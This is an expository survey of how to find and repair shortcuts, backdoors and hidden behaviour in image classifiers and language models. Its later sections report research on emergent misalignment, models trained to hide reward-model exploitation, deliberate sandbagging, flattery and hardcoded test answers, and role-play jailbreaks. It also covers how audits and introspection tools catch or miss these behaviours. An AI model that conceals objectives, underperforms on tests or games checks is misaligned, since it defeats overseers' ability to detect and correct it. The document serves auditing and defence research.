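The cycle starts with a few images that show the artefact. To find them, Pahde and colleagues compute a heat map for every image in a class and look for groups of heat maps that differ from the rest. In a ResNet50 trained on ISIC2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, one group showed black circles from the microscope, which always lie in the same part of the picture. Rulers can lie anywhere, so their heat maps did not form a group, but the ruler images did when the researchers compared how much each neuron in a later layer contributed to the output.

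When a network uses a shortcut very often, the examples it affects may not look unusual. In a test on heart recordings, the researchers added noise to half of the recordings of one condition, and the affected recordings then looked typical of that condition. Someone therefore has to inspect the large groups as well as the unusual ones.

Other shortcuts don't form either kind of group. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) examined networks that estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand, and the hands in the dataset are all scaled to a similar size, so the letter looks larger beside a small child's hand. The networks had learned to use the size of the letter. Looking at the image parts that drove individual neurons revealed this shortcut, while grouping the explanations did not.

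With a few examples in hand, the engineer fits a concept vector *v* for the artefact and calculates a bias score for every image:

*s*(*x*) = *v* · *a*(*x*)

In a layer with two neurons, an activation of (3, 1) and a vector of (0.6, 0.8) give a score of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. People then correct the labels of the highest-scoring images, and the engineer refits the vector. They repeat these two steps until the labels stop changing.

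The ranking works better at some layers than at others. For pacemakers in chest X-rays, Pahde and colleagues' vector had an AUC of 0.70 at the fourth convolutional layer of a VGG16 and 0.98 at the tenth. Vectors usually work better than the best single neuron. At the tenth layer, the average precision for band-aids was 1.00 with a vector and 0.29 with a neuron, where 1 means that every image with the artefact ranks above every image without it. But in the last block of ResNet50, one neuron detected pacemakers better than the vector did (0.95 against 0.77), so both are worth trying. The ranking also revealed artefacts that were missing from the existing labels, including barely visible ink.

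The last step before the repair is to map where the artefact lies. The bias score is a sum with one term per neuron, here 1.8 and 0.8, and a heat-map method can trace these terms back to the pixels. A brightness threshold then turns the heat map into a mask. For timestamps planted in endoscopy images, 74% of the heat map fell inside the timestamp's true area with the best ResNet50 layer and 28% with the worst. The layer that gave the best map did not always give the best ranking.

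The masks for the microscope circle scored poorly on the usual measure: the area they shared with the true artefact was never more than 16% of the two areas combined, because the networks responded only to the edge of the circle. This may not matter for a repair, which has to act on what the network uses.

### What each repair needs

| Repair | Name in the papers | What the engineer needs | What it changes |
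|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution penalty | RRR | A mask for each affected image, further training | Weights |
| Vector penalty | RR-ClArC | A concept vector, further training | Weights |
| Augmentation | a-ClArC | A concept vector, further training | Weights |
| Reweighting or retraining | – | Artefact labels, the full training set | Weights |
| Projection | P-ClArC | A concept vector and the average score of clean images | Activations, while the network is in use |

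Fitting a vector also takes labels, but only "present" or "absent" for a sample of images.

#### Penalties

Both penalties add a term to the loss that training minimises:

total loss = classification error + *λ* × penalty

The attribution penalty uses the gradient of the classification error, which measures how much the error would change if each pixel changed slightly. The mask *m* is 1 on the artefact and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying the two leaves only the artefact's pixels:

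penalty = ‖∇ₓ error(*x*) ∘ *m*‖²

For a two-pixel image with a lesion on the first pixel, a ruler on the second and a gradient of (3, 4), the penalty is 4² = 16. Training can lower it by making the network less sensitive to the ruler alone or to everything. If the gradient shrinks to (1.5, 2), the penalty falls to 4, although the ruler matters as much as before relative to the lesion. Pahde and colleagues (2023) used a version that divides by the length of the gradient. They introduced it because gradients vary a lot and make training unstable, but it also prevents training from lowering the penalty just by shrinking the whole gradient. In the example, it gives 4/5 = 0.8 before and after the shrinkage.

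A mask is no use against a colour shift, which has no location. The vector penalty works on the activations instead:

penalty = (∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*)²

This penalty is the square of the derivative that TCAV uses. It applies whenever a small step along the artefact's vector would change the network's output. Augmentation instead uses the vector during further training to raise every image's bias score to the level that is normal for images with the artefact. The artefact then seems to be present in every image, so it no longer predicts the class.

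#### Reweighting and retraining

Labels alone are enough to change how much each image counts in training. Take 200 images:

- 90 melanomas with ink and 10 without
- 10 moles with ink and 90 without.

If each image in the two small groups counts nine times, all four groups carry the same weight and ink no longer predicts melanoma. Reweighting fails when a group is empty. In ISIC2019, band-aids appear only beside one type of harmless mole, so there are no melanomas with band-aids to reweight. The engineer would have to remove the band-aid images, paste band-aids into other images or collect new photographs. Pahde and colleagues note that retraining from scratch after every round of Reveal2Revise often takes too much computation, and that discarding images loses the other information in them.

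#### Projection

Projection needs no training. While the network is running, it replaces each image's bias score with the average score of clean images, *c*:

*a*′ = *a* − (*s* − *c*)*v*

The activation (3, 1) has a score of 2.6. If clean images average 1.0, the excess is 1.6, and the correction subtracts 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.96, 1.28). The corrected activation is (2.04, −0.28), and its score is 2.04 × 0.6 − 0.28 × 0.8 = 1.0, the clean average.

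The example also shows two risks. The second activation is now negative, which many layers never produce, so the rest of the network may handle it badly. An image without the artefact can also have a high score for a legitimate reason. If the first neuron responds to pigmentation, a dark lesion might give the activation (1, 2.5). Its score is also 2.6, so projection changes it to (0.04, 1.22) and nearly erases the sign of melanoma. This is called collateral damage. Reactive projection reduces it by correcting only images that appear to contain the artefact, so it is only as reliable as the detector that selects them.

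### How well the repairs worked

Pahde and colleagues planted one artefact in each of three image datasets: a microscope circle in 20% of melanoma images, a timestamp in 10% of endoscopy images showing disease, and extra brightness in 10% of chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test images, then on test images that all contain the artefact, whatever their class.

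| Network and repair | Microscope circle | Timestamp | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, no repair | 85 / 25 | 97 / 67 | 83 / 53 |
| Attribution penalty | 82 / 73 | 97 / 96 | – |
| Vector penalty | 82 / 64 | 96 / 95 | 83 / 82 |
| Projection | 42 / 58 | 78 / 88 | 77 / 78 |
| Reactive projection | 84 / 59 | 97 / 89 | 83 / 78 |
| ResNet50, no repair | 87 / 28 | 97 / 62 | 81 / 44 |
| Attribution penalty | 84 / 51 | 97 / 82 | – |
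| Vector penalty | 86 / 76 | 97 / 96 | 82 / 79 |
| Projection | 82 / 59 | 83 / 92 | 72 / 76 |
| Reactive projection | 87 / 60 | 97 / 92 | 81 / 76 |
| Vision transformer, no repair | 81 / 27 | 93 / 42 | 80 / 25 |
| Attribution penalty | 77 / 59 | 92 / 54 | – |
| Vector penalty | 81 / 31 | 93 / 42 | 80 / 31 |
| Projection | 81 / 30 | 93 / 43 | 80 / 32 |
| Reactive projection | 81 / 30 | 93 / 42 | 80 / 32 |

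The vector penalty nearly eliminated the effects of the timestamp and the extra brightness on the two convolutional networks. The attribution penalty did as well against the timestamp on VGG16, but left a gap of 15 points on ResNet50. The effect of the microscope circle was harder to remove, and the best accuracy, 76% with the vector penalty on ResNet50, is still 11 points below that network's original accuracy on clean images.

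Plain projection cut VGG16's accuracy on clean skin images from 85% to 42%, and ResNet50's accuracy on clean endoscopy images by 14 points. The paper's main text overstates projection's performance by saying that all the repairs kept clean accuracy high. The reactive version avoided almost all of this loss. Neither version matched the vector penalty on images with the artefact, probably because, as Pahde and colleagues suggest, a network can't learn another way to do the task without further training.

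The vector penalty reduced the vision transformer's measured sensitivity to the artefact to 0.00 on all three datasets, but the network's accuracy on images with the artefact hardly changed. The penalty had directly optimised the measurement meant to check the repair. The artefact presumably still affected the output in ways that the vector did not capture. An engineer should therefore judge a repair by the network's errors on altered images and never by the quantity that the repair minimises.

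The masks in the table were exact, because the researchers knew where they had placed the artefacts. Masks made automatically from the bias score did almost as well on VGG16, with 73% for the microscope circle (the same as with exact masks) and 95% for the timestamp. On ResNet50 they did worse, with 43% for the circle and 76% for the timestamp, compared with 51% and 82% for exact masks.

Projection did best on the heart recordings. The planted noise made the network report the affected condition in 43% of recordings that did not have it. The attribution penalty lowered this to 32%, the vector penalty to 9% and projection to 2%, and none of them reduced accuracy on clean recordings. Overall accuracy would have been a poor guide to the problem because, with 23 conditions to predict, it was still 94% before the repair.

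#### Real artefacts

Planted artefacts allow exact measurement, but can make repairs look more effective than they would be on real artefacts. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues tried to correct three networks for a planted piece of text and for real band-aids by retraining only the last layer. On images with the text, the attribution penalty worked best for a ResNet-18, raising accuracy from 36% to 76%, and augmentation worked best for an EfficientNet, raising it from 30% to 79%. No repair brought a VGG-16 above 32%, and they concluded that retraining the last layer was not enough to teach it another strategy.

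On images with band-aids, the largest gain for any network was about three points, from 71.5% to 74.4%, and it lowered the score on the original images by two points. There was less room for improvement because the networks already scored 71% to 80%. The researchers had also cut the band-aids out of some images and pasted them into others, where they may have covered part of the lesion, and repairing the network can't restore what they hid.

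A classifier can have several such faults at once, and repairing one can make the network rely more on an untreated shortcut. The researchers repaired the VGG-16 for skin markings, then for band-aids, then for rulers, keeping the earlier penalties in the loss each time so that the network would not relearn an old shortcut. After three rounds, the share of the heat map that fell on the artefact had dropped from 18% to 15% for markings, from 46% to 16% for band-aids and from 24% to 9% for rulers. Predictions improved much less than the heat maps did, with accuracy rising by 0.6, 3.0 and 3.1 points on images with the artefacts and falling by 0.2 points on the original images.

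### Repair through expert rules

The repairs so far are meant to stop a network from using certain features. An expert can also specify which features it should use, for example with the rule that a red, octagonal sign is a stop sign. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, search for images on which a network breaks such rules and retrain the network on those images.

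The network normally outputs only "stop sign", so the researchers first add outputs for "red" and "octagonal". Each is a linear classifier that reads a hidden layer and returns a number between 0 and 1, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researchers train these classifiers on 7,227 generated pictures that combine a shape, a colour and a symbol at random, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. They use generated pictures because octagons and the word "STOP" always occur together on real roads, so a classifier trained on real signs could not tell them apart.

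Fuzzy logic then calculates how true the rule is. In the version used for images, "A and B" is the smaller of the two values, "A or B" is the larger, and "not A" is 1 − A. "A implies B" means "not A, or B". Suppose the outputs are 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.95 for stop sign. "Red and octagonal" is 0.8, and its negation is 0.2, so the value of "red and octagonal implies stop sign" is the larger of 0.2 and 0.95, which is 0.95. If small changes to the pixels lower "stop sign" to 0.1 without changing the other two outputs, the value falls to 0.2 and the network has broken the rule.

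Because this value has a gradient, any standard attack can minimise it. The researchers mainly used projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters the pixels in many small steps. An ordinary attack on a stop sign may succeed by making the network predict grey instead of red. The network's outputs are then wrong but consistent with the rule, since a grey sign shouldn't count as a stop sign. An attack on the rule has to keep "red" and "octagonal" and remove "stop sign". The rules also work in reverse, so another attack can keep "stop sign" and remove "octagonal". Ordinary attacks miss this error because the label stays correct, but an engineer would expect it from a network that recognises the sign by a shortcut.

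Dankworth and colleagues prove that every output that breaks a rule such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign" also counts as a success in an ordinary attack on "stop sign". In an earlier position paper, also called *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) expected examples that break such rules to be especially efficient for retraining, because each one pinpoints a fault in the network's logic.

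#### Traffic signs with a planted shortcut

To test this, Dankworth and colleagues pasted a small square into every training image in a German traffic sign dataset, using a different colour for each class. They trained five types of network on these images, then retrained each on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images. The table shows the average F1 score over five runs. The last two columns use images altered by ordinary PGD attacks.

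| Network | Original images, before | Ordinary retraining | Rule-based retraining | Attacked images, ordinary | Attacked images, rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | .522 | .965 | .965 | .890 | .849 |
| M3 | .989 | .989 | .989 | .909 | .794 |
| ResNet-8 | .296 | .861 | .881 | .659 | .645 |
| VGG-16 | .689 | .988 | .993 | .943 | .937 |
| Vision transformer | .132 | .926 | .939 | .885 | .676 |

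Retraining with the rules raised the vision transformer's score from .132 to .939, but ordinary adversarial retraining, which uses no rules or concepts, raised it to .926. Retraining on attacks in the wrong direction, which made images obey the rules more closely, raised it to .925. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from something other than the rules. The planted square is small and easy for any attack to disrupt, so retraining on almost any attacked images probably teaches a network not to rely on it. The comparison lacks a network retrained on clean images alone, which would show how much the attacks contributed.

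Rule-based retraining did slightly better than ordinary retraining on the original images, but the difference was clearly larger than the variation between runs only for the vision transformer. On ordinary attacks, rule-based retraining did worse for every network, and much worse for the transformer (.676 against .885). Ordinary retraining had an advantage in this comparison because it had used attacks of the same kind.

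Weak concept outputs may have limited the method. The stop-sign rule in the experiments required both "octagonal" and the word "STOP". In the transformer with the planted shortcut, the output for "octagonal" had an F1 score of .998, but the output for "STOP" had only .500. In the transformer trained on ordinary signs, the "STOP" output had .196. An attack on a rule that contains such a weak output may fool only the concept classifier.

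The rules can be wrong too. One of them, as printed in the paper, classifies every round white sign with a red border as a "no entry" sign. Speed limit signs all fit that description, and their own rules contradict this one. A domain expert would have caught the error quickly. Dankworth and colleagues also warn against measuring success by how well a network's outputs satisfy the rules, because a network that never detects an octagon can't violate a rule about octagons.

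#### A small code model

The researchers repeated the experiment on a language model with 0.8 billion parameters that looks for memory-safety bugs in C code. Roughly, their rule is that an unsafe memory operation combined with a missing check or a risky size calculation implies a vulnerability. The attacks rewrote code without changing what the programs do, for instance by renaming a function or adding a comment. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs on the ordinary test set.

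| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | .649 ± .008 | .569 ± .046 |
| After ordinary adversarial retraining | .589 ± .037 | .423 ± .167 |
| After rule-based retraining | .650 ± .003 | .587 ± .040 |

Unlike ordinary retraining, rule-based retraining did not damage the model. Its F1 gain of .018 is less than half the standard deviation, so these runs don't show that it improved the model.

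### Finding and changing the responsible neurons

Engineers can also look for the few neurons behind a fault and change only those. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called SHARPEN that does this. Its main example is removing a trojan, the kind of planted fault that Casper and colleagues used to compare tools.

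SHARPEN runs an image with the trigger through the faulty network and through a clean version from before the attack. It estimates Shapley values for the neurons in both, which here measure how much each neuron contributed to the output. A neuron's suspicion score is the difference between its two values:

suspicion = |contribution in the faulty network − contribution in the clean network|

The tool averages these scores over each layer and picks the most suspicious layers, then the most suspicious neurons within them. In a VGG16, the last two fully connected layers had the highest scores.

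The second stage searches for new weights for these neurons. It draws a batch of random changes, scores each one and shifts the next batch towards the changes that scored best. The score combines how often the fault still occurs, how much clean accuracy the network has lost, how far its activations are from normal and how large the change is. The search needs no gradients, but it is practical only because the first stage leaves just a few weights to change.

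Sun and colleagues report that SHARPEN lowered the success rate of trojans in a VGG13 by an average of 98.7%, while clean accuracy fell by about 1%. In a ResNet18, the success rate fell by 99.97% and clean accuracy rose by 4.7%, perhaps because the attack had damaged it. Repairing a VGG16 took about three minutes, compared with almost 11 hours for CARE, an earlier search-based tool.

These figures are hard to apply to natural shortcuts. A trojaned network has an earlier, clean version, and an engineer who still has it could often just use that instead. A classifier that learned to rely on rulers from its original training data never had a clean version to subtract. On ordinary adversarial examples, the tool also reduced the attack's success by 95% and 99.8%, but the researchers had made both the repair examples and the test examples by attacking the original network. A new attack on the repaired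 network might still succeed.

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) needs no clean copy. It records which neurons are active for normal and for adversarial inputs and treats each record as a graph. It then trains a second network to tell the two kinds of graph apart and uses an explanation method to find the neurons that distinction depends on. DeepProv switches off neurons that are active only on adversarial inputs and moves others part of the way towards their usual value on normal inputs. With a setting of one half, for example, an activation of 5 whose usual value is 2 becomes 3.5. Because the weights don't change, this is closer to projection than to SHARPEN's repair.

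Each candidate change gets a trade-off score:

score = change in accuracy on normal inputs + average change in accuracy on adversarial inputs

If a change lowers accuracy by 2 points on normal inputs and raises it by 30 and 20 points against two attacks, its score is the average gain of 25 minus 2, or 23. DeepProv discards changes that score zero or less and tries the rest in combination, starting with the highest-scoring. Across image classifiers and malware detectors, changes to a single layer raised accuracy on adversarial inputs by about 55% on average. Ben Hmida and colleagues also found cases where switching off one neuron raised it by 20%.

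The score gives equal weight to normal accuracy and adversarial accuracy. A clinic that rarely sees an adversarial image would not want to lose ten points of accuracy on its ordinary patients to gain eleven on attacks. The same approach could in principle compare accuracy on images with and without rulers, but the engineer would have to weight the two terms by how common rulers are and how much harm each kind of error does.

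Both tools rely on the assumption that a few neurons cause most of the fault. This may not always hold, since the melanoma classifier that Dreyer and colleagues pruned remained sensitive to red skin.

### Choosing a repair

An engineer who has the training data and can retrain the network should probably start by doing so. If the data include enough counterexamples, such as inked moles, reweighting is the simplest option. If they don't, the engineer can add the artefact to images of the other classes or collect new counterexamples. Retraining on the adjusted data encourages the network to learn another way of doing the task, which projection can't do.

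When full retraining is impractical, the penalties are the next choice. For a convolutional network and an artefact with a clear location, both are worth trying, because the attribution penalty did better on VGG16 and the vector penalty did better on ResNet50. For a colour cast or a change in brightness, only the vector penalty applies. For a vision transformer, the attribution penalty was the only one of these repairs that helped noticeably, and it fell far short of a full repair. The strength *λ* needs tuning in every case. Pahde and colleagues tried up to 24 values, and the best ones for the vector penalty ranged from 10 to 5 × 10¹².

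Reactive projection suits a network that is already in use and can't be retrained soon. It takes little time, does little harm to clean images and can be switched off. Plain projection is safe only if a test on clean images shows no loss.

Rules make sense where experts can state them exactly and the network's concept outputs are accurate. Traffic sign recognition nearly meets these conditions, but melanoma diagnosis doesn't, because the features on the dermatologists' checklist suggest melanoma without proving it. Weight repair guided by a clean copy of the network is mainly useful against trojans when the clean copy lacks later training that the engineer wants to keep.

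Before trying any of these repairs, the engineer should decide how much valid accuracy it is acceptable to lose, and for which class. The ISIC2019 accuracies are averages over eight types of lesion, so a loss of three points could consist mostly of missed melanomas.

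## Finding and repairing hidden behaviour in language models

A melanoma classifier produces a single score, and dermatologists can list most of the signs that should affect it. A language model produces text, so an engineer first has to choose something to measure, such as the probability of a particular word or the share of answers that a second model grades as harmful. Nobody can list in advance every concept a model learns from a large part of the web, or every subject on which it might misbehave, so the engineer may have to look for a fault without knowing what kind it is.

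Suppose a model recommends the same investment fund to nearly everyone who asks. The engineer can look for the reason in four places:

- The model's internal features. A feature that stands for the fund's owner may be active just before the model names the fund.
- The training data, which may contain hundreds of documents that praise the owner.
- The model's own account. When the engineer asks for a reason, the model may answer that the fund has low fees.
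- The model's behaviour under questioning. If the engineer raises the fees in the prompt and the model still recommends the fund, low fees can't be the whole reason.

Low fees are a respectable reason, and a model can give them fluently whether or not they had any effect on its answer.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues removed a shortcut from a text classifier by having a person inspect its features. The classifier sorted biographies into professors and nurses, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Reweighting the training examples can't fix this, because there are no female professors or male nurses to count more heavily.

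Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the features that the classifier's accuracy depends on. The features come from sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia's activations.
2. Have a person read each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant features.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same data, with those features still off.

In step 1, the researchers need to know how much the classifier's error *m* would change if a feature's activation *a* were zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so they estimate the change from the gradient:

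effect ≈ ∇ₐ*m* × (0 − *a*)

If a feature has an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3, removing it would raise the error by an estimated −0.3 × −2 = 0.6, so the classifier relies on it. To make the estimate more accurate, the researchers use gradients from ten points between the feature's actual activation and zero.

The researchers found 67 features in this step. For each one, they looked at the passages of ordinary text that activated it most and the words whose probability it affected most. They judged 55 irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.

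The table shows the results on a balanced test set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% means it ignores gender. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
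| Concept-based probe | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier effectively classified by gender. After SHIFT and further training, it was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data, although its own training data included no labelled female professors or male nurses. Having a person choose the features also gave higher accuracy for the worst-performing group than automatically choosing the 55 features with the largest effect on gender accuracy, even though the automatic method used the balanced labels.

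The test was fairly easy in one respect, because Marks and colleagues had built the gender problem themselves and knew what an irrelevant feature would probably look like. A reader who doesn't know which shortcut to expect might keep some of the 55 features. The autoencoders also missed 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and reading features wouldn't reveal a shortcut in that part.

### The features behind emergent misalignment

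A fault can spread far beyond the task that caused it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on computer code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

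The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, looked for the cause by comparing the model's features before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o, which gave 2.1 million features.
2. They ran 44 test questions through the original and the fine-tuned models and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features, which means adding a multiple of the feature's vector to the activations while the model writes. They kept the ten features that produced the most misaligned answers.
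4. They subtracted the same vectors from the activations of misaligned models, to see whether the bad answers became rarer.
5. They named the ten features after reading the texts that activated them most.

Steering too strongly makes a model incoherent, so the researchers limited the strength for each feature so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. Steering with any of the ten features could produce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned ones. This is much better evidence that the features influence misalignment than a rise in activation, which might be only a side effect of the fine-tuning.

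The most powerful feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. An engineer who examined only the toxic persona feature would therefore have had a correct but incomplete explanation of the fault.

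Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text. Playing a bad character makes bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character along with its other habits. Two other lines of evidence support this account. When the researchers rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, the models sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in the reasoning they wrote before answering. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights, and steering with a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents from a training corpus for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

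#### Retraining and early warning

The repair needed very little data. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. (The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in the text and 200 in a summary table, although 35 steps of four make 140.) Fine-tuning on the same amount of correct health advice, unrelated to code, left 0.5% of answers misaligned.

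These figures come from the 44 test questions. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good data seems to suppress the general misbehaviour but leave more of the tendency to write insecure code, so the engineer should test for both.

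The toxic persona feature can also serve as an early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, the share of bad data needed to produce misaligned answers was between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject. The feature became clearly more active at 5%, when the test questions still showed no misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, which gave no misaligned answers to the same questions but was more deceptive in other tests.

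Wang and colleagues say that their task was relatively straightforward because they already knew about the fault, could reproduce it with a fixed set of test questions and had the model from just before a short fine-tuning run. When they repeated the search for active features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But they used the test questions to identify which features caused the misalignment, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a fault that nobody has noticed.

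### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

An engineer who knows which features carry the bad character can stop fine-tuning from strengthening them. One way is concept ablation, which removes the concept's direction from the activations while the model trains. It works like projection in an image classifier, except that the weights are still changing. The model can't lower its training error by using those features, so it has to learn the task another way.

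*BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a related method, which selects a small set of features that control misalignment and discourages fine-tuning from strengthening them. In tests on six subject areas, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, with no loss of quality on the task the model was learning. A 95% reduction would lower a rate of 40% misaligned answers to 2%. However, the misalignment returned when fine-tuning went on for long enough, apparently through other features or layers. Changes to the method only partly restored the reduction.

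The same problem arises in a classifier with two sufficient explanations. Blocking one makes the other more useful for reducing the training loss, and a longer training run gives the network more time to learn it. Engineers using this method should test the model's answers throughout the run, because the blocked features will look normal even if the fault comes back some other way.

The choice of features also needs a control. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the directions for the bad character from a model before any misaligned version of it exists, which makes it easier to argue that these directions are a cause of the fault and not a by-product. The paper also compares its interventions with random sets of directions of the same size, to test whether blocking works merely because removing any directions disrupts fine-tuning.

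### Auditing a model for an unknown fault

Marks, Wang and their colleagues knew which fault they were looking for. An audit is a harder test, because the investigators know at most that something may be wrong. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one of the first such audits. The researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of its reward model, a second network that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing about the objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

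That is encouraging, but four teams are too few to show how often such audits succeed or which evidence mattered most. People also can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI agent investigate 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety.

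The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that showed it and by training it on documents that described it. The resulting models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using a weaker and a stronger method. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. An audit succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. The table shows the average success rate for some of the tools.

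| Tool added to chat | What the tool does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | Has the model continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | Fixes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri | Supplies transcripts from an automatic auditor | 30.9% |
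| Honesty steering | Adds a vector for honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the audits where it could have used text completion, it never did.

The averages hide large differences between the models. Text completion succeeded in over 80% of audits of models trained on documents, probably because continuing a document resembles their training. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A commercial model with a hidden behaviour might resemble either group, or neither.

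#### Why more evidence can make an audit worse

Adding the best single tool to chat raised the score by 22.5 points, but the benchmark doesn't test giving an investigator several extra tools at once, which could plausibly improve or worsen the results.

Different tools find different behaviours. With Petri's transcripts, the investigator recognised the behaviour in 41 of 64 audits of models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it did so in only 37 of 64 audits of models that secretly protect animals, compared with 60 using chat alone. The transcripts seem to have distracted it, since it questioned the models about a third as often and spent many of its questions on ideas from the transcripts. Honesty steering was worse, as it often made models confess falsely to misbehaviour, and the investigator followed these false leads.

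An investigator can also have the right evidence and miss its meaning. One planted behaviour was to hardcode the answers to a program's tests and present this as a real solution. A sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for hardcoded answers. Such clues helped a great deal when the investigator followed them up. For one group of models that opposed AI regulation, features about regulation raised the number of successful audits from one to eight out of 16.

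It may be safer to combine tools by running a separate investigation with each, pooling the guesses and testing every guess on new prompts. This keeps a noisy tool from distorting the whole search. The pool will contain more false guesses, so the final tests need to correct for the number of guesses tested.

#### Training a model to report on itself

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models' accounts of their own behaviour more reliable. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have a known behaviour. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, which makes each copy describe its behaviour when asked. An auditor can add the same adapter to a new fine-tuned version of Llama and ask it the same questions.

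With the adapter, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of audits. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the lead may be as small as one point. The adapter also worked on models unlike those it was trained on. It revealed that seven of nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in code, although its output never mentioned the code.

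The most informative test used a Llama-based replica of the model with the hidden objective. The model's answers revealed two of its 52 behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it, but they never mentioned the objective of getting high scores from the reward model. An engineer who relied on these answers might repair the 16 behaviours without repairing the objective that caused them.

The adapter's reports can also be false. Two models in an earlier audit had learned to hide their abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers reported this behaviour, but so did 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that don't behave this way. A single report is therefore weak evidence. The adapter also reports a behaviour less often if the model already had it before the researchers trained the adapter.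 Only 8% to 10% of answers mentioned such behaviours, compared with 22% to 26% for behaviours added afterwards.

### When internal tools add something to prompting

The best tools in AuditBench need no access to the model's activations. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pando* that a tool for looking inside a model can seem useful when the investigator could have learned the same thing by asking the model. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those facts. In one scenario, the model decides whether to break a safety policy, and the facts include whether logging is on and how closely the model is supervised.

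A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully. Another third learned to give a false explanation based on facts the rule didn't use, and the rest were not trained to explain themselves. An AI investigator saw ten decisions by a model, sometimes with the model's explanation or the output of one internal tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, gradients, which show how strongly each fact affects the decision, raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and a tool that reads words from the middle layers gave no reliable benefit. They mostly reflected which facts were in the input, whether or not the rule used them.

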